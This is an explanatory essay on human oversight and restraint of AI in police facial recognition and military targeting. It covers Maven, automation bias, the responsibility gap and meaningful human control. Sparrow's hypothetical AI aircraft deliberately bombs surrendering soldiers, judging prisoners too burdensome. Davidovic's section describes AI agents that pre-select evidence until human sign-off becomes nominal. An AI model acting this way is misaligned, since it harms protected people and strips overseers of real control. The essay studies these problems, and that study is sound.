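# Human oversight of AI in surveillance, privacy and war: the arguments and the evidence

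## What human oversight means when AI is used to watch people or to fight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is any arrangement by which people can understand, approve, correct, stop or later review what an AI system does. Hospitals and banks need it too, but mistakes do the most harm where the state uses force or takes away liberty. Police forces now scan crowds for wanted faces, and armed forces use software to find targets to bomb. Nearly everyone who writes about these uses agrees that a person must be responsible for them, but they disagree about what that person has to do and whether certain uses should be allowed.

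That second disagreement is about restraint, meaning limits set in advance on what AI may do, or on how fast or how widely it may do it. Unlike oversight, which puts a person in charge of a use, these limits apply no matter who is in charge.

British police practice includes both oversight and restraint. When a facial recognition camera flags a passer-by, an officer provides oversight by comparing the camera image with the watchlist photo before anyone approaches. The College of Policing's *Watchlist*, national guidance for officers in England and Wales, adds restraint by tying the list of faces to a specific operation or policing objective, so even a careful officer may not search for somebody else. In war, many ships carry rapid-fire guns that shoot down incoming missiles under the oversight of an operator who can cancel the attack. An example of restraint is a 1995 protocol that bans lasers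 designed to blind people permanently, however well their use is supervised.

Oversight works only as well as the person doing it performs at the time, whereas restraint fails if people set the wrong limits or nobody enforces them. The two also depend on each other. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that commanders can foresee what a self-targeting weapon will hit only if strict limits on targets, area and time keep the possible outcomes few. On that view, some restraint must be in place before a person can meaningfully supervise the weapon.

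### From a camera to an arrest

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist in real time. A senior officer, usually a superintendent or above, first authorises the deployment. Police draw up the watchlist and put up signs. As people pass the camera, the software turns each face into a numerical template and scores its similarity to the templates on the list. A score above a chosen threshold produces an alert. An officer then judges whether the camera image and the watchlist picture show the same person, allowing for such things as dim light or a lowered head, and decides whether to approach. Any arrest comes after this step, which the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) calls adjudication.

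People set the threshold, and their choice affects every later decision. A high threshold produces fewer false positives (people flagged wrongly) but misses more wanted people. The British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) reports that in laboratory tests, at the settings two large police forces use, the software had an 89% chance of recognising someone on the watchlist. With 10,000 images on the list, it had at most a 1 in 6,000 chance of flagging someone who was not on it.

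Suppose 60,000 people pass the camera and ten of them are on the list. At those rates, the system would flag about nine of the ten and, at the worst rate, about ten other people as well, so about half the alerts would be wrong. The only safeguard against a police stop, or even a wrongful arrest, for those ten people is an officer comparing two photographs.

The software has taken over the searching. According to the same guide, searching for a suspect takes two weeks or more on average with traditional methods, but hours or sometimes minutes with facial recognition.

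### From a sensor to a strike

The military chain is longer. A drone or satellite records a scene, somebody notices a possible target, and analysts check it against other intelligence. According to Defense One (2026), a news outlet that covers the US military, a "weaponeer" then matches targets with available munitions, a lawyer tells the commander what various strikes would do, and planning staff turn the results into orders for aircrews.

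People once did nearly all of this by hand, but sensors have long collected more than people can review. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Maven, built by Palantir, is the main AI targeting platform of the US armed forces. Its image-recognition models draw a yellow box around possible targets in live video. The user picks one, compares the aircraft or weapons that could reach it by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all on one screen. Since late 2024 Maven has also used Claude, a language model from Anthropic. The combined system can generate target lists, rank them by strategic importance and review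 damage reports after an attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, the Maven platform helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS thinks the platform can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but its figures cover only speed and staffing, and it gives no error rate. Defense One notes that US policy still has humans select every target, and it sees the strike on a girls' school at Minab as a sign that targeting can move faster than humans can check it. However, Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes Maven's role in that strike as unconfirmed.

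### Where a person can act

Both chains offer the same five openings for human judgement, and only one of them is the familiar moment of approval.

| Point | Live facial recognition | Military force |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to field the system | A force adopts the technology; a senior officer authorises each deployment | A state reviews whether a new weapon is lawful |
| Setting its limits | Watchlist, threshold, place, hours | Types of target, area, duration, number of strikes |
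| Approving one action | An officer compares the pictures and decides whether to approach | A commander approves a strike on a particular target |
| Stopping it | An officer dismisses the alert, or a superior ends the deployment | An operator cancels the attack or deactivates the weapon |
| Reviewing and punishing | Inspectors, regulators and courts examine the record | Investigators examine the strike; courts punish violations |

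Specialists differ on when human oversight matters most. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices the EU's own institutions, favours the period when the system is running, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). Horowitz, whose former Pentagon office rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, emphasises the earlier decisions to authorise force and to launch. Many ordinary missiles, he notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), cannot be called back once they are in the air. The two positions suit different systems, since a facial recognition alert leaves time for a second look and a missile in flight may not.

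Focusing on the last person in the chain can also hide the role of people who acted earlier. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes the US destroyer John S. McCain, which turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017. Ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Federal investigators then found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, yet nobody responsible for that design has faced any known consequence. The ship's system was fairly ordinary automation, and even more designers and testers work on an AI product before an operator uses it.

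### In, on and out of the loop

The three main terms in this subject were given their usual military definitions by Human Rights Watch in 2012. A system with a human *in the loop* acts only on a person's command. A system with a human *on the loop* acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. A system with a human *out of the loop* acts with no person involved at the time.

The Phalanx, a gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980, can move between the first two. Normally an operator controls it directly. When more missiles arrive than a person can track, the operator switches on an automatic mode and the gun engages them by itself. Horowitz illustrates the third case with an imagined missile that looks for its own target after launch, when radio links are jammed and nobody can overrule it.

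DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop using the phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". One of his complaints is that which phrase applies depends on how one defines the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop of driving the car but on the loop of keeping its distance. His more serious complaint is that the phrases set no standard for what the person contributes. Somebody who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, still counts as in the loop. The operator of one Army gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds certifies each target, but has so little time that some critics class the operator as out of the loop.

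Horowitz would drop the phrases too, for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks they suggest constant supervision, which even conventional weapons lack and US policy on autonomous weapons has never required. That policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't specify how or when a person must be involved. DiNapoli prefers "meaningful human control", a stricter standard favoured by many states and the Red Cross, which requires control to be real rather than nominal. The phrases Horowitz would drop are still useful for describing a person's place in the process, as long as nobody takes them as a measure of what that person knows or can change.

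### Weapons that select targets, and software that suggests them

An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention once it is activated. It doesn't have to contain AI. A landmine qualifies because the victim's step sets it off. A decision-support system is software that gathers or ranks information, or recommends actions, but leaves the formal decision to a person. Maven is a decision-support system, based on how CSIS describes its use.

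Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that autonomous weapons and decision-support software go wrong in different ways. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies an object can strike it at once, while the same mistake by decision-support software causes harm only when a person acts on it. But an autonomous weapon operates during a mission, whereas the software can also shape the earlier stages, when staff set objectives and draw up target lists. The test for the weapon is therefore whether its user could foresee and limit what it would hit, and for the software it is whether the person weighed the suggestion or had become what Blanchard and Bruun call a "passive approver".

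The distinction also affects which systems a treaty would cover. In August 2026 the ICRC again urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and to limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as warships and radars. Such a treaty would not cover Maven as long as a person approves each strike. But the EDPS observes that if that person accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation".

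### Three duties in war

The law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law) places three duties on attackers, whatever tool they use. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian property. Fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to defend themselves must not be attacked, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution means that attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose the weapon and method that will spare civilians most, give a warning where circumstances permit, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

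All three depend on facts that can change in minutes. In one of the ICRC's examples, an army requisitions a civilian vehicle to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target while it carries them, but probably not afterwards. The ICRC concludes that people must make these judgements, and that anyone who activates an autonomous weapon must first assess every strike it might carry out, throughout the area and period in which it is active.

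### How supervisors go wrong

Automation bias means relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy or the other evidence warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control the system. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when an officer stops a stranger because of a face recognition match although the two photographs plainly differ. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came, as when an officer misses a wanted man they might otherwise have recognised.

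Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which a person rejects a recommendation they would have done better to follow. An officer who has just dealt with two false alerts may dismiss a third that is correct. Training is difficult because warning people against trusting the machine may reduce overreliance but increase aversion.

Even a well-balanced supervisor faces a difficulty that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 and the EDPS quotes. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. The person needs a way to intervene, the information to judge the output, the freedom to overrule it, and the intention to use that freedom for the people at risk. An officer whose superiors frown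 on every override lacks the freedom to overrule, even if the manual grants it.

More capable AI eases some problems of human oversight and worsens others. By late 2026, AI systems can pick out objects in live video, check a face against thousands of others in moments, read documents in bulk, write software and carry out long tasks with little help. In some jobs, human intervention already makes the outcome worse. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles the launch more safely.

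But a better system also tends to be used more. A system that produces 100 recommendations a day and gets one in 100 wrong makes one mistake a day. If its error rate falls to one in 1,000 and its output rises to 2,000, it makes two mistakes a day, hidden among twenty times as many recommendations. The real increases may be larger. An unnamed US intelligence official, whom CSIS cites from a recent book on Maven, said language models had increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

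Language models also produce a kind of output that is harder to check. An analyst who doubts a detection marked by a yellow box can look at the video again. But a language model can report a pattern across thousands of detections, and to check it properly an analyst would have to review all of them, which is the work the software was bought to save.

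## Arguments that people must decide on the use of force

Software can already search for targets faster than a room full of analysts, so anyone who wants a person to make the final decision needs to explain why. Philosophers and lawyers have offered several arguments. Some depend on machines making mistakes, while others would apply even to a machine that never made one, and the two kinds lead to quite different rules.

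### Who answers for a wrongful death

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) summarises his idea as a gap that opens when a machine adapts its behaviour to its surroundings, so that nobody can fully predict its actions and nobody is responsible for them. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow took up the same problem with an imagined case in which an aircraft run by an AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the AI recognised the surrender but attacked anyway, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, which raises the question of whom a court should charge when an AI does it.

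Sparrow's argument has three steps:

1. An army fights justly only if some person can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. When a highly autonomous weapon kills wrongly, it is unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and it makes no sense to blame the machine.
3. So it is wrong to send such weapons to war.

Sparrow bases the first step on respect. In his view, an army that kills people without anyone being held responsible treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that war produces some accidents for which nobody could fairly be held responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically have this result, including anti-personnel mines.

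Blaming the programmers is fair if they were careless. But if the manufacturer warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, the army accepted that risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience will come to act in ways that its makers neither chose nor could predict. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those actions to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

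Armed forces prefer to blame the commander, as they do with artillery, where whoever orders the guns to fire accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this works well enough for the weapons of 2007 but is harder to justify for a weapon promoted for its ability to choose its own targets. If the weapon really does choose them, the commander's orders influence the attack without determining it, and a court that convicted the commander would be punishing someone for a decision they did not control.

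Sparrow argues that we can hold a machine responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer in a way that moves us. Switching off a drone is therefore not punishment. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, and losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, so the army would gain nothing by building it.

He compares such machines to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to be blamed for them. An army could declare that the officer in charge is always responsible for what the machine does, so that someone answers for the deaths, but this would be unjust to the officer.

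Simpson and Müller use Sparrow's example of child soldiers against him. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in northern Uganda and neighbouring countries, and Simpson and Müller think its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are clearly to blame for the killings. They argue that it is negligent to hand a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it, just as it is to give a learner driver the car keys and stay at home.

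This deals with reckless deployments, but Kony is an easy case because he wanted the killings. A harder case is an army that tests a weapon for years, finds that it attacks surrendering soldiers less often than pilots do, and uses it exactly as its makers specified. If the weapon then bombs the column, it is hard to see how anyone was negligent.

Simpson and Müller accept that nobody might be to blame if an autonomous weapon kills a civilian even though everyone responsible for it did their job. They borrow the idea of a "tolerance level" from engineering, meaning the reliability a system ought to reach. An engineer who builds a bridge to the right standard isn't to blame if it collapses in rain so heavy that it comes once in 300 years. For a weapon, the tolerance level would be how reliably it must attack only fighters. Regulators would answer for setting that level, engineers for building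 to it, and commanders for staying within the conditions it assumes.

So they close part of Sparrow's gap and defend the rest as tolerable. The disagreement is about whether justice requires a culprit for each wrongful death, as his first step assumes, or only people with clear duties to prevent it. Peacetime practice favours the weaker requirement. A company may sell a malaria drug that makes a few patients hallucinate, and may owe those patients compensation, without having done wrong by selling it. But the patients choose to take the drug for their own good, whereas civilians in a war zone have not agreed to the risk.

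Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, pointed out in a 2013 report that criminal law holds commanders liable for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent it, or failed to punish it afterwards. He wondered whether commanders would understand a robot's programming well enough for that rule to apply. The remedies he listed included naming the responsible person in advance, fitting the weapons with recorders, and reviewing the footage of every lethal use. An officer who knowingly takes on that responsibility has less reason to complain than the one in Sparrow's dilemma, but a court would still have to decide how much punishment to impose for an attack the officer didn't choose.

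Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, worries that commanders will use the software as a pretext for giving up responsibility that is properly theirs. If Filler is right, armies should be wary of announcing that a gap in responsibility exists, since officers would be the first to use it as an excuse.

### Killed without anyone deciding

Heyns thought there was a deeper issue than legal blame. He argued that it would be wrong to let autonomous weapons decide whom to kill even if they could obey the law of armed conflict and would save lives overall. In his view, a human being must deliberate before taking a life and accept moral responsibility for the death. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter", as he put it in UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. He thought machines could neither deliberate in this way nor accept that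 responsibility, because "machines lack morality and mortality", and so should not have the power of life and death over anyone, including enemy soldiers. He held that no degree of technical competence could outweigh this objection.

The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) argues for a legal duty on the same grounds in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*. He says everyone has a right to life and to due process, which others may override only in limited conditions. Somebody must therefore determine whether those conditions hold, and an automated process doesn't give a human life the consideration it is due. Asaro concludes that no state or soldier may let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has judged that force legitimate "in each and every case". He applies the duty to police and border forces as well as armies, and suggests that similar arguments might cover automated arrest,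 detention and surveillance.

Artillery is a problem for both arguments. Gunners often never see the people they kill, and if they deliberate at all, it is about map coordinates. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim, then ordinary bombardment has been violating it for more than a century, and killing a soldier with a shell is not obviously more respectful than killing him with a robot.

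A defender of the dignity argument could condemn all indirect fire, but that position is close to pacifism. Heyns goes a little way in that direction when he says that the lack of human deliberation was among the reasons for banning landmines. A defender could instead ask for less, as Heyns himself does when he requires only that "a human being somewhere" decide to use lethal force and take responsibility for the lives lost. A commander who studies a stretch of open sea, and then launches a weapon that will attack only warships there for the next hour, has deliberated at least as carefully as an officer in charge of artillery. On that reading, dignity doesn't rule out autonomous weapons in general.

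Heyns's complaint that delegation removes a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible" still holds despite the comparison. A gun crew can decide not to fire, up to the last second, if someone reports a school at the coordinates. Once an autonomous weapon has started searching for targets, nobody considers the particular person it finds, even if somebody could have. This objection applies mainly to weapons that target people. It has much less force against weapons that target radars, so it supports the ICRC's distinction between the two.

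Heyns also argues that soldiers can show mercy. A soldier may lawfully shoot a sleeping enemy but occasionally decides not to, while a machine that its makers have calibrated to the legal minimum will never show more restraint than that. This is true, but the soldier's freedom also allows for massacres, and Heyns doesn't estimate whether mercy or massacres happen more often.

The absolute version of the argument, Heyns's overriding rule, would forbid autonomous weapons even in a battle where they would kill ten civilians and soldiers would kill twenty. Most people who object to that will want to treat dignity as one consideration among several. Even Sparrow, who with Asaro and two others founded a group that campaigns against these weapons, concedes in *Robots and Respect* that the case for calling them evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, though he still thinks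 it strong enough to justify a ban.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make a related argument, that a machine cannot kill for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, rejects this and argues that nothing is wrong in principle with autonomous weapons. One reply to the argument is that if the machine has no reasons of its own, the reasons that count are those of the people who sent it, which is how we already think about a missile.

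### Weighing lives against advantage

Proportionality weighs expected civilian harm against expected military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Software might estimate that a strike will kill four civilians and has a 90% chance of destroying an ammunition store, but those estimates don't determine whether four deaths are too many. A model trained on past strikes could predict how much civilian harm commanders usually accept, but they may have accepted too much.

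The argument is that an attack is lawful only if somebody has weighed the harm against the advantage, and that a person must do this because statistics can inform the judgement but can't make it. Sparrow shows how much that person has to know. The number of civilian deaths that the law would permit depends on what destroying the target is meant to achieve, whether there are other ways to attack it or reach the same goal, which weapons are available, and what would happen if the attackers waited. Heyns adds that lawyers explain the rule with phrases like "common sense" and "good faith". Having the software explain itself doesn't help much either. *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from INSS, a research institute of the US National Defense University, argues that a list of the data an algorithm weighted most heavily doesn't explain the ethical judgement about whether to act.

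All this shows that a person must decide how many civilian deaths a given advantage is worth, but not that the person must decide at the moment of each strike. A commander could order a weapon to attack only where it detects no civilians, and leave the detecting to the machine. Heyns reports a proposal of roughly this kind, in which commanders would keep the proportionality judgement, at least at first, and machines would take over other tasks. How well this works depends on how much time passes between the instruction and the strike. An instruction given at dawn may be wrong by noon if the front has moved and the target no longer matters.

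Sparrow also argued that the duty of distinction requires human judgement, because he thought machines would misread what they see. He pointed out that children climb on old tanks in playgrounds, that men in many places carry rifles as a matter of honour, and that a badly wounded soldier can look just like one lying in ambush. He found it hard to imagine a computer sorting out such cases without human-level intelligence. This part of his argument has aged worst. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes how agents built on language models can read patrol reports, intercepted messages and drone footage together, and can treat a discrepancy between them as a clue. These agents may still misjudge the wounded soldier, but people can now measure how often they do.

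### Arkin's case for machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, thinks that machines could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. According to Sparrow's account of his work, Arkin argues that a robot can take greater risks to be sure of its target, will have better sensors and combine information faster, and won't be affected by fear, anger or the biases that distort human decisions. Arkin would build in an "ethical governor", software that holds the weapon to the legal and ethical rules. Sparrow replies that ethics isn't a list of rules with a procedure for settling conflicts between them. But Arkin compares robots with actual soldiers, who don't apply such a list perfectly either.

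Heyns, a critic of these weapons, presents much of the case for them fairly. He imagines a soldier who meets a stranger and can't tell whether the stranger is a fighter. The soldier may shoot at once out of an instinct to survive, whereas a robot can move closer and fire only if fired upon. Robots also don't act out of revenge, or torture anyone unless somebody has programmed them to. Heyns notes that states might even be obliged to use such a machine if it followed the law better than soldiers do.

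However, the robot in that example can wait because nobody dies if the stranger shoots it. The same is true of a remotely controlled robot, and a person can then make the decision from a safe distance. A human operator could also use the better sensors. Much of Arkin's case therefore supports moving soldiers out of danger, which is possible while still leaving the decision to them.

Full autonomy adds speed, freedom from the operator's biases, and the ability to carry on when the enemy jams the radio link. In an April 2026 policy paper, ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group) calls the jammed link the strongest operational argument for removing human supervision. But while the link is jammed, nobody can stop a mistake.

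Even if Arkin turns out to be right, Simpson and Müller don't think it's enough to count the dead. They adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for most people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. This leaves only 11 expected deaths but still seems wrong, because it makes some people less safe for the benefit of others.

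Autonomous weapons resemble the policy with the unlucky million in that they remove one side's soldiers from danger and leave the other side's civilians facing machines. Simpson and Müller reply that the comparison depends on what those civilians would otherwise face, which is an army of human soldiers who also make mistakes. If the machines would kill fewer civilians, the change is more like removing the risk for half the population and halving it for the rest. The benefit is unequal, but nobody is worse off. They therefore require that the weapons endanger enemy civilians less than an all-human force would, and that the remaining danger be as low as technology allows.

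This is probably the best available answer to the claim that only a person may decide, but it has a weakness. Comparing the machines with an all-human force makes them look better than they should if the same army could use the same sensors with people making the decisions. A test that covers only conduct within one war also leaves out any effect on how often wars happen. Heyns observes that machines might reduce the deaths in each conflict and still increase the total, since leaders who risk no soldiers may fight more readily. If the weapons cut civilian deaths per war by a third but doubled the number of wars, civilian deaths would rise by a third.

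### Control without a finger on the button

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for human control that don't require constant supervision. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

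A drone might circle an area for two hours and dive onto any enemy radar that switches on. Israel's Harpy, which Heyns lists among existing systems, is a weapon of this type. The drone's commander wants to destroy air defences but also has strong reasons not to hit a hospital. If the enemy parks a radar beside a hospital and the drone can sense only radio emissions, it will attack anyway. The drone fails the tracking condition because it responds to the commander's reason for attacking but not to the reasons for sparing the hospital.

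A better sensor could fix this, as could restricting the drone to open desert, where the facts it can't detect are unlikely to come up. Tracing would fail if the officer who launches the drone took a short course and never learned that a civilian weather radar might also attract it, and if the designers never considered how the army would use it. The officer would have decided to launch, but nobody in the chain would have had the understanding that tracing requires.

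So a weapon can meet both conditions without anyone watching it, and having a person approve every shot doesn't guarantee that it meets them. If that's right, a system with the human out of the loop may be permissible when people have set suitable limits on it beforehand. Heyns's own examples support this view. He thinks a weapon that only returns fire on a conventional battlefield might comply with the law, while one that has to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in ordinary clothes might not.

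The theory also treats the responsibility gap as a defect in the weapon. If no informed person can answer for a weapon, the army shouldn't field it until that is fixed. The two conditions don't settle whose reasons the weapon should follow when they conflict. A commander under pressure may accept a risk to civilians that the designers would reject or the law would forbid. A weapon that followed only the commander's reasons would be under somebody's control but might still be dangerous.

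### What the approver approves

The arguments so far depend on the person who approves a strike, or sets the limits on a weapon, knowing what they are dealing with. Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, doubts that this will remain true. She writes about AI agents, which are language models with memory, tools and a layer of software that lets them plan and act step by step.

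Suppose a commander tells such an agent that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks it to find out which. The agent breaks the order into smaller tasks, directs drones and other sensors, and chooses which sensor to trust when they disagree. If it has stored a record that tree shade changed the apparent colour of a similar vehicle last time, it may proceed at a lower level of confidence. The programmers may have written a rule about when to consult a person, but the language model has to interpret that rule too. The agent has made most of the decisions behind a recommendation before anyone sees it.

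Davidovic's argument, put step by step, is this:

1. Human judgement controls a strike only if it forms part of the explanation of why that target was hit.
2. The main explanation of a strike lies in the intentions behind the mission and the evidence about the target.
3. When agents combine the data and manage the battle, they interpret the intentions and select the evidence.
4. So a person who signs off at the end supplies no real judgement, however conscientious they are.

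Davidovic compares the approver to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder, and that the suspect owns the right type of gun. The officer leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere, and the prosecutor brings charges in good faith. An innocent person ends up in court because of what the officer left out, and hardly at all because of the prosecutor's signature. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Davidovic applies the same reasoning to targeting, asking what the final human authorisation is "actually authorizing" if the agent has already made the decisions that matter.

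She admits that nobody outside the armed forces knows how far they have gone in using language-model agents. Lattice, a battle-management platform from the US company Anduril, merges data from thousands of sensors, but there is no public evidence that such agents run it. The US military's January 2026 AI strategy does call for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and the Pentagon's innovation unit has offered $100 million in prizes for systems that let people command groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language.

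Approval becomes hollow when the approver has no practical way to find out what information is missing and nobody else can be held responsible for the omission. Selection alone does not make it hollow. Commanders have always depended on other people's summaries, and a general in any modern war sees only the small part of the intelligence that staff officers think worth showing, yet nobody calls the general's approval hollow. The general can ask the analyst what the summary left out. The analyst understands the question, has some idea of what a general would want to know, and can lose rank for a dishonest answer. The police officer in Davidovic's own analogy is also someone we can blame.

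How well an operator can judge a target is a matter of degree, and it depends a great deal on the system's design. In *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, a post by a doctoral researcher in international law, Villar distinguishes software that displays information for people to assess from software that generates finished target profiles. Villar argues that only the profiles prevent the operator from judging whether a target is lawful, because they remove the context needed for that judgement. This seems about right for a profile that gives only a name and a score, but too strong for one that comes with the original footage and half an hour to watch it.

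Sparrow described a version of this in 2007, in which a fighter pilot's display turns radar data into icons labelled friend or foe. He asked whether we could blame the pilot for trusting a wrong label.

The answer depends partly on what the pilot could have noticed. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak and a strong form of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without checking evidence that contradicts it. An analyst who approves a target without opening the attached video is negligent. In the strong form, the person has seen the contrary evidence but follows the machine anyway. An analyst who opens the video, sees children playing in the yard and still approves, because the software is usually right, has deferred to it and given up the judgement the job exists to provide.

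An analyst with little confidence in their own judgment might be wise to trust a system with a good record. Jovchevski and colleagues agree that deference can be rational when a machine clearly outperforms people at a task they can't check in reasonable time. But they describe a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant is creditworthy, and defers to software that rates the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the software's training data contained too few people with irregular incomes like the applicant's. That specific reason to distrust the software makes the deference unreasonable, despite the officer's self-doubt.

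Both forms of bias require that the contrary evidence was accessible, meaning that a competent person in that role could have recognised it with reasonable effort. If an agent has filtered the evidence out, or the workload leaves no time to look, the approver isn't biased, and may approve the wrong strike despite being careful and properly sceptical. An army can discipline an analyst who doesn't look, and can perhaps train one who defers too readily, but neither measure helps if the system never showed the analyst the relevant video.

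This also limits what extra time can achieve. ARI wants Congress to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. Five seconds may stop a person from approving by reflex, but it won't let them discover what an agent has left out. ARI's other proposal addresses this problem more directly, since it would require developers to document a system's training data and known failures before the military signs a contract.

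Davidovic considers having people monitor the agents in real time, but thinks they could do it only with the help of more agents, and would then be judging how well the software was running instead of whether the target was lawful. She regards a ban on language-model agents in these roles as unrealistic. Because she expects so little of oversight, she asks for more restraint. Her main advice is to stop counting a nominal approval as a safeguard, and to put the effort into testing and into hard limits that don't depend on a language model's interpretation.

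### If the machines get better

If a weapon could recognise fighters, civilians and surrendering soldiers more reliably than any human, the worries about playground tanks and wounded men would largely disappear. So would the claim that people must decide because they follow the law better, and Arkin's argument might then imply a duty to use the weapon. A person would still have to decide how many civilian deaths a military gain is worth, but could often do so before launch.

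Better accuracy doesn't close the responsibility gap, and it may widen the gap for any single death. An army that deploys an unreliable weapon is negligent, so we know whom to blame. If the weapon has an excellent record, deploying it looks reasonable, and in the rare case where it bombs a surrendering column, there may be nobody to blame. Such deaths would be far rarer, but Sparrow disagrees with Simpson and Müller about whether that makes up for the lack of anyone to hold responsible.

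Heyns designed the dignity argument to hold even if autonomous weapons were perfectly accurate. It does, though mainly for weapons that target people. Having a supervisor watch a screen while the machine picks individuals does not satisfy the argument, so anyone who accepts it must reject in advance any use in which the machine chooses which people to attack.

Human approval becomes more of a formality as the software improves, because people who almost never find an error have less reason to look for one, and the system does more of the work that once taught them to recognize errors. Approval is also meant to ensure that somebody is responsible and that somebody has thought about the person who will be killed. Merely signing off on an assessment that a machine has put together does neither, however accurate the assessment is. If approval were only meant to catch errors, an army could honestly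 drop it once the machine was accurate enough.

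## Arguments that surveillance needs human judgement and fixed limits

Most arguments about surveillance concern software that works. Mistakes matter too, as they do in war, since a false match can put an innocent person in jail, but better software makes them rarer. A more accurate weapon at least kills fewer people by accident, whereas a government that can correctly name everyone at a protest, and search what each of them wrote beforehand, is more dangerous to its critics than one whose software often gets the names wrong.

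An officer who checks the software's output for errors therefore deals with only part of the problem. The officer may correctly confirm that the woman in the picture spoke at the rally, even though the police should not have been looking for her.

### What it costs to watch someone

For most of history, governments left most people unwatched partly because they lacked the resources to watch them. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the US Supreme Court considered the police's use of a GPS tracker to follow a suspect's car for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Four weeks of constant watching would have taken a large team and several vehicles, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important case.

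Alito gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, put an FBI agent's pay and benefits at about $50 an hour. Following a car through a city unnoticed takes about five cars, so that one is in position whichever way the suspect turns.

| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars following covertly | $275 | $184,800 |
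| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the cheapest carrier | $0.04 | $30 |

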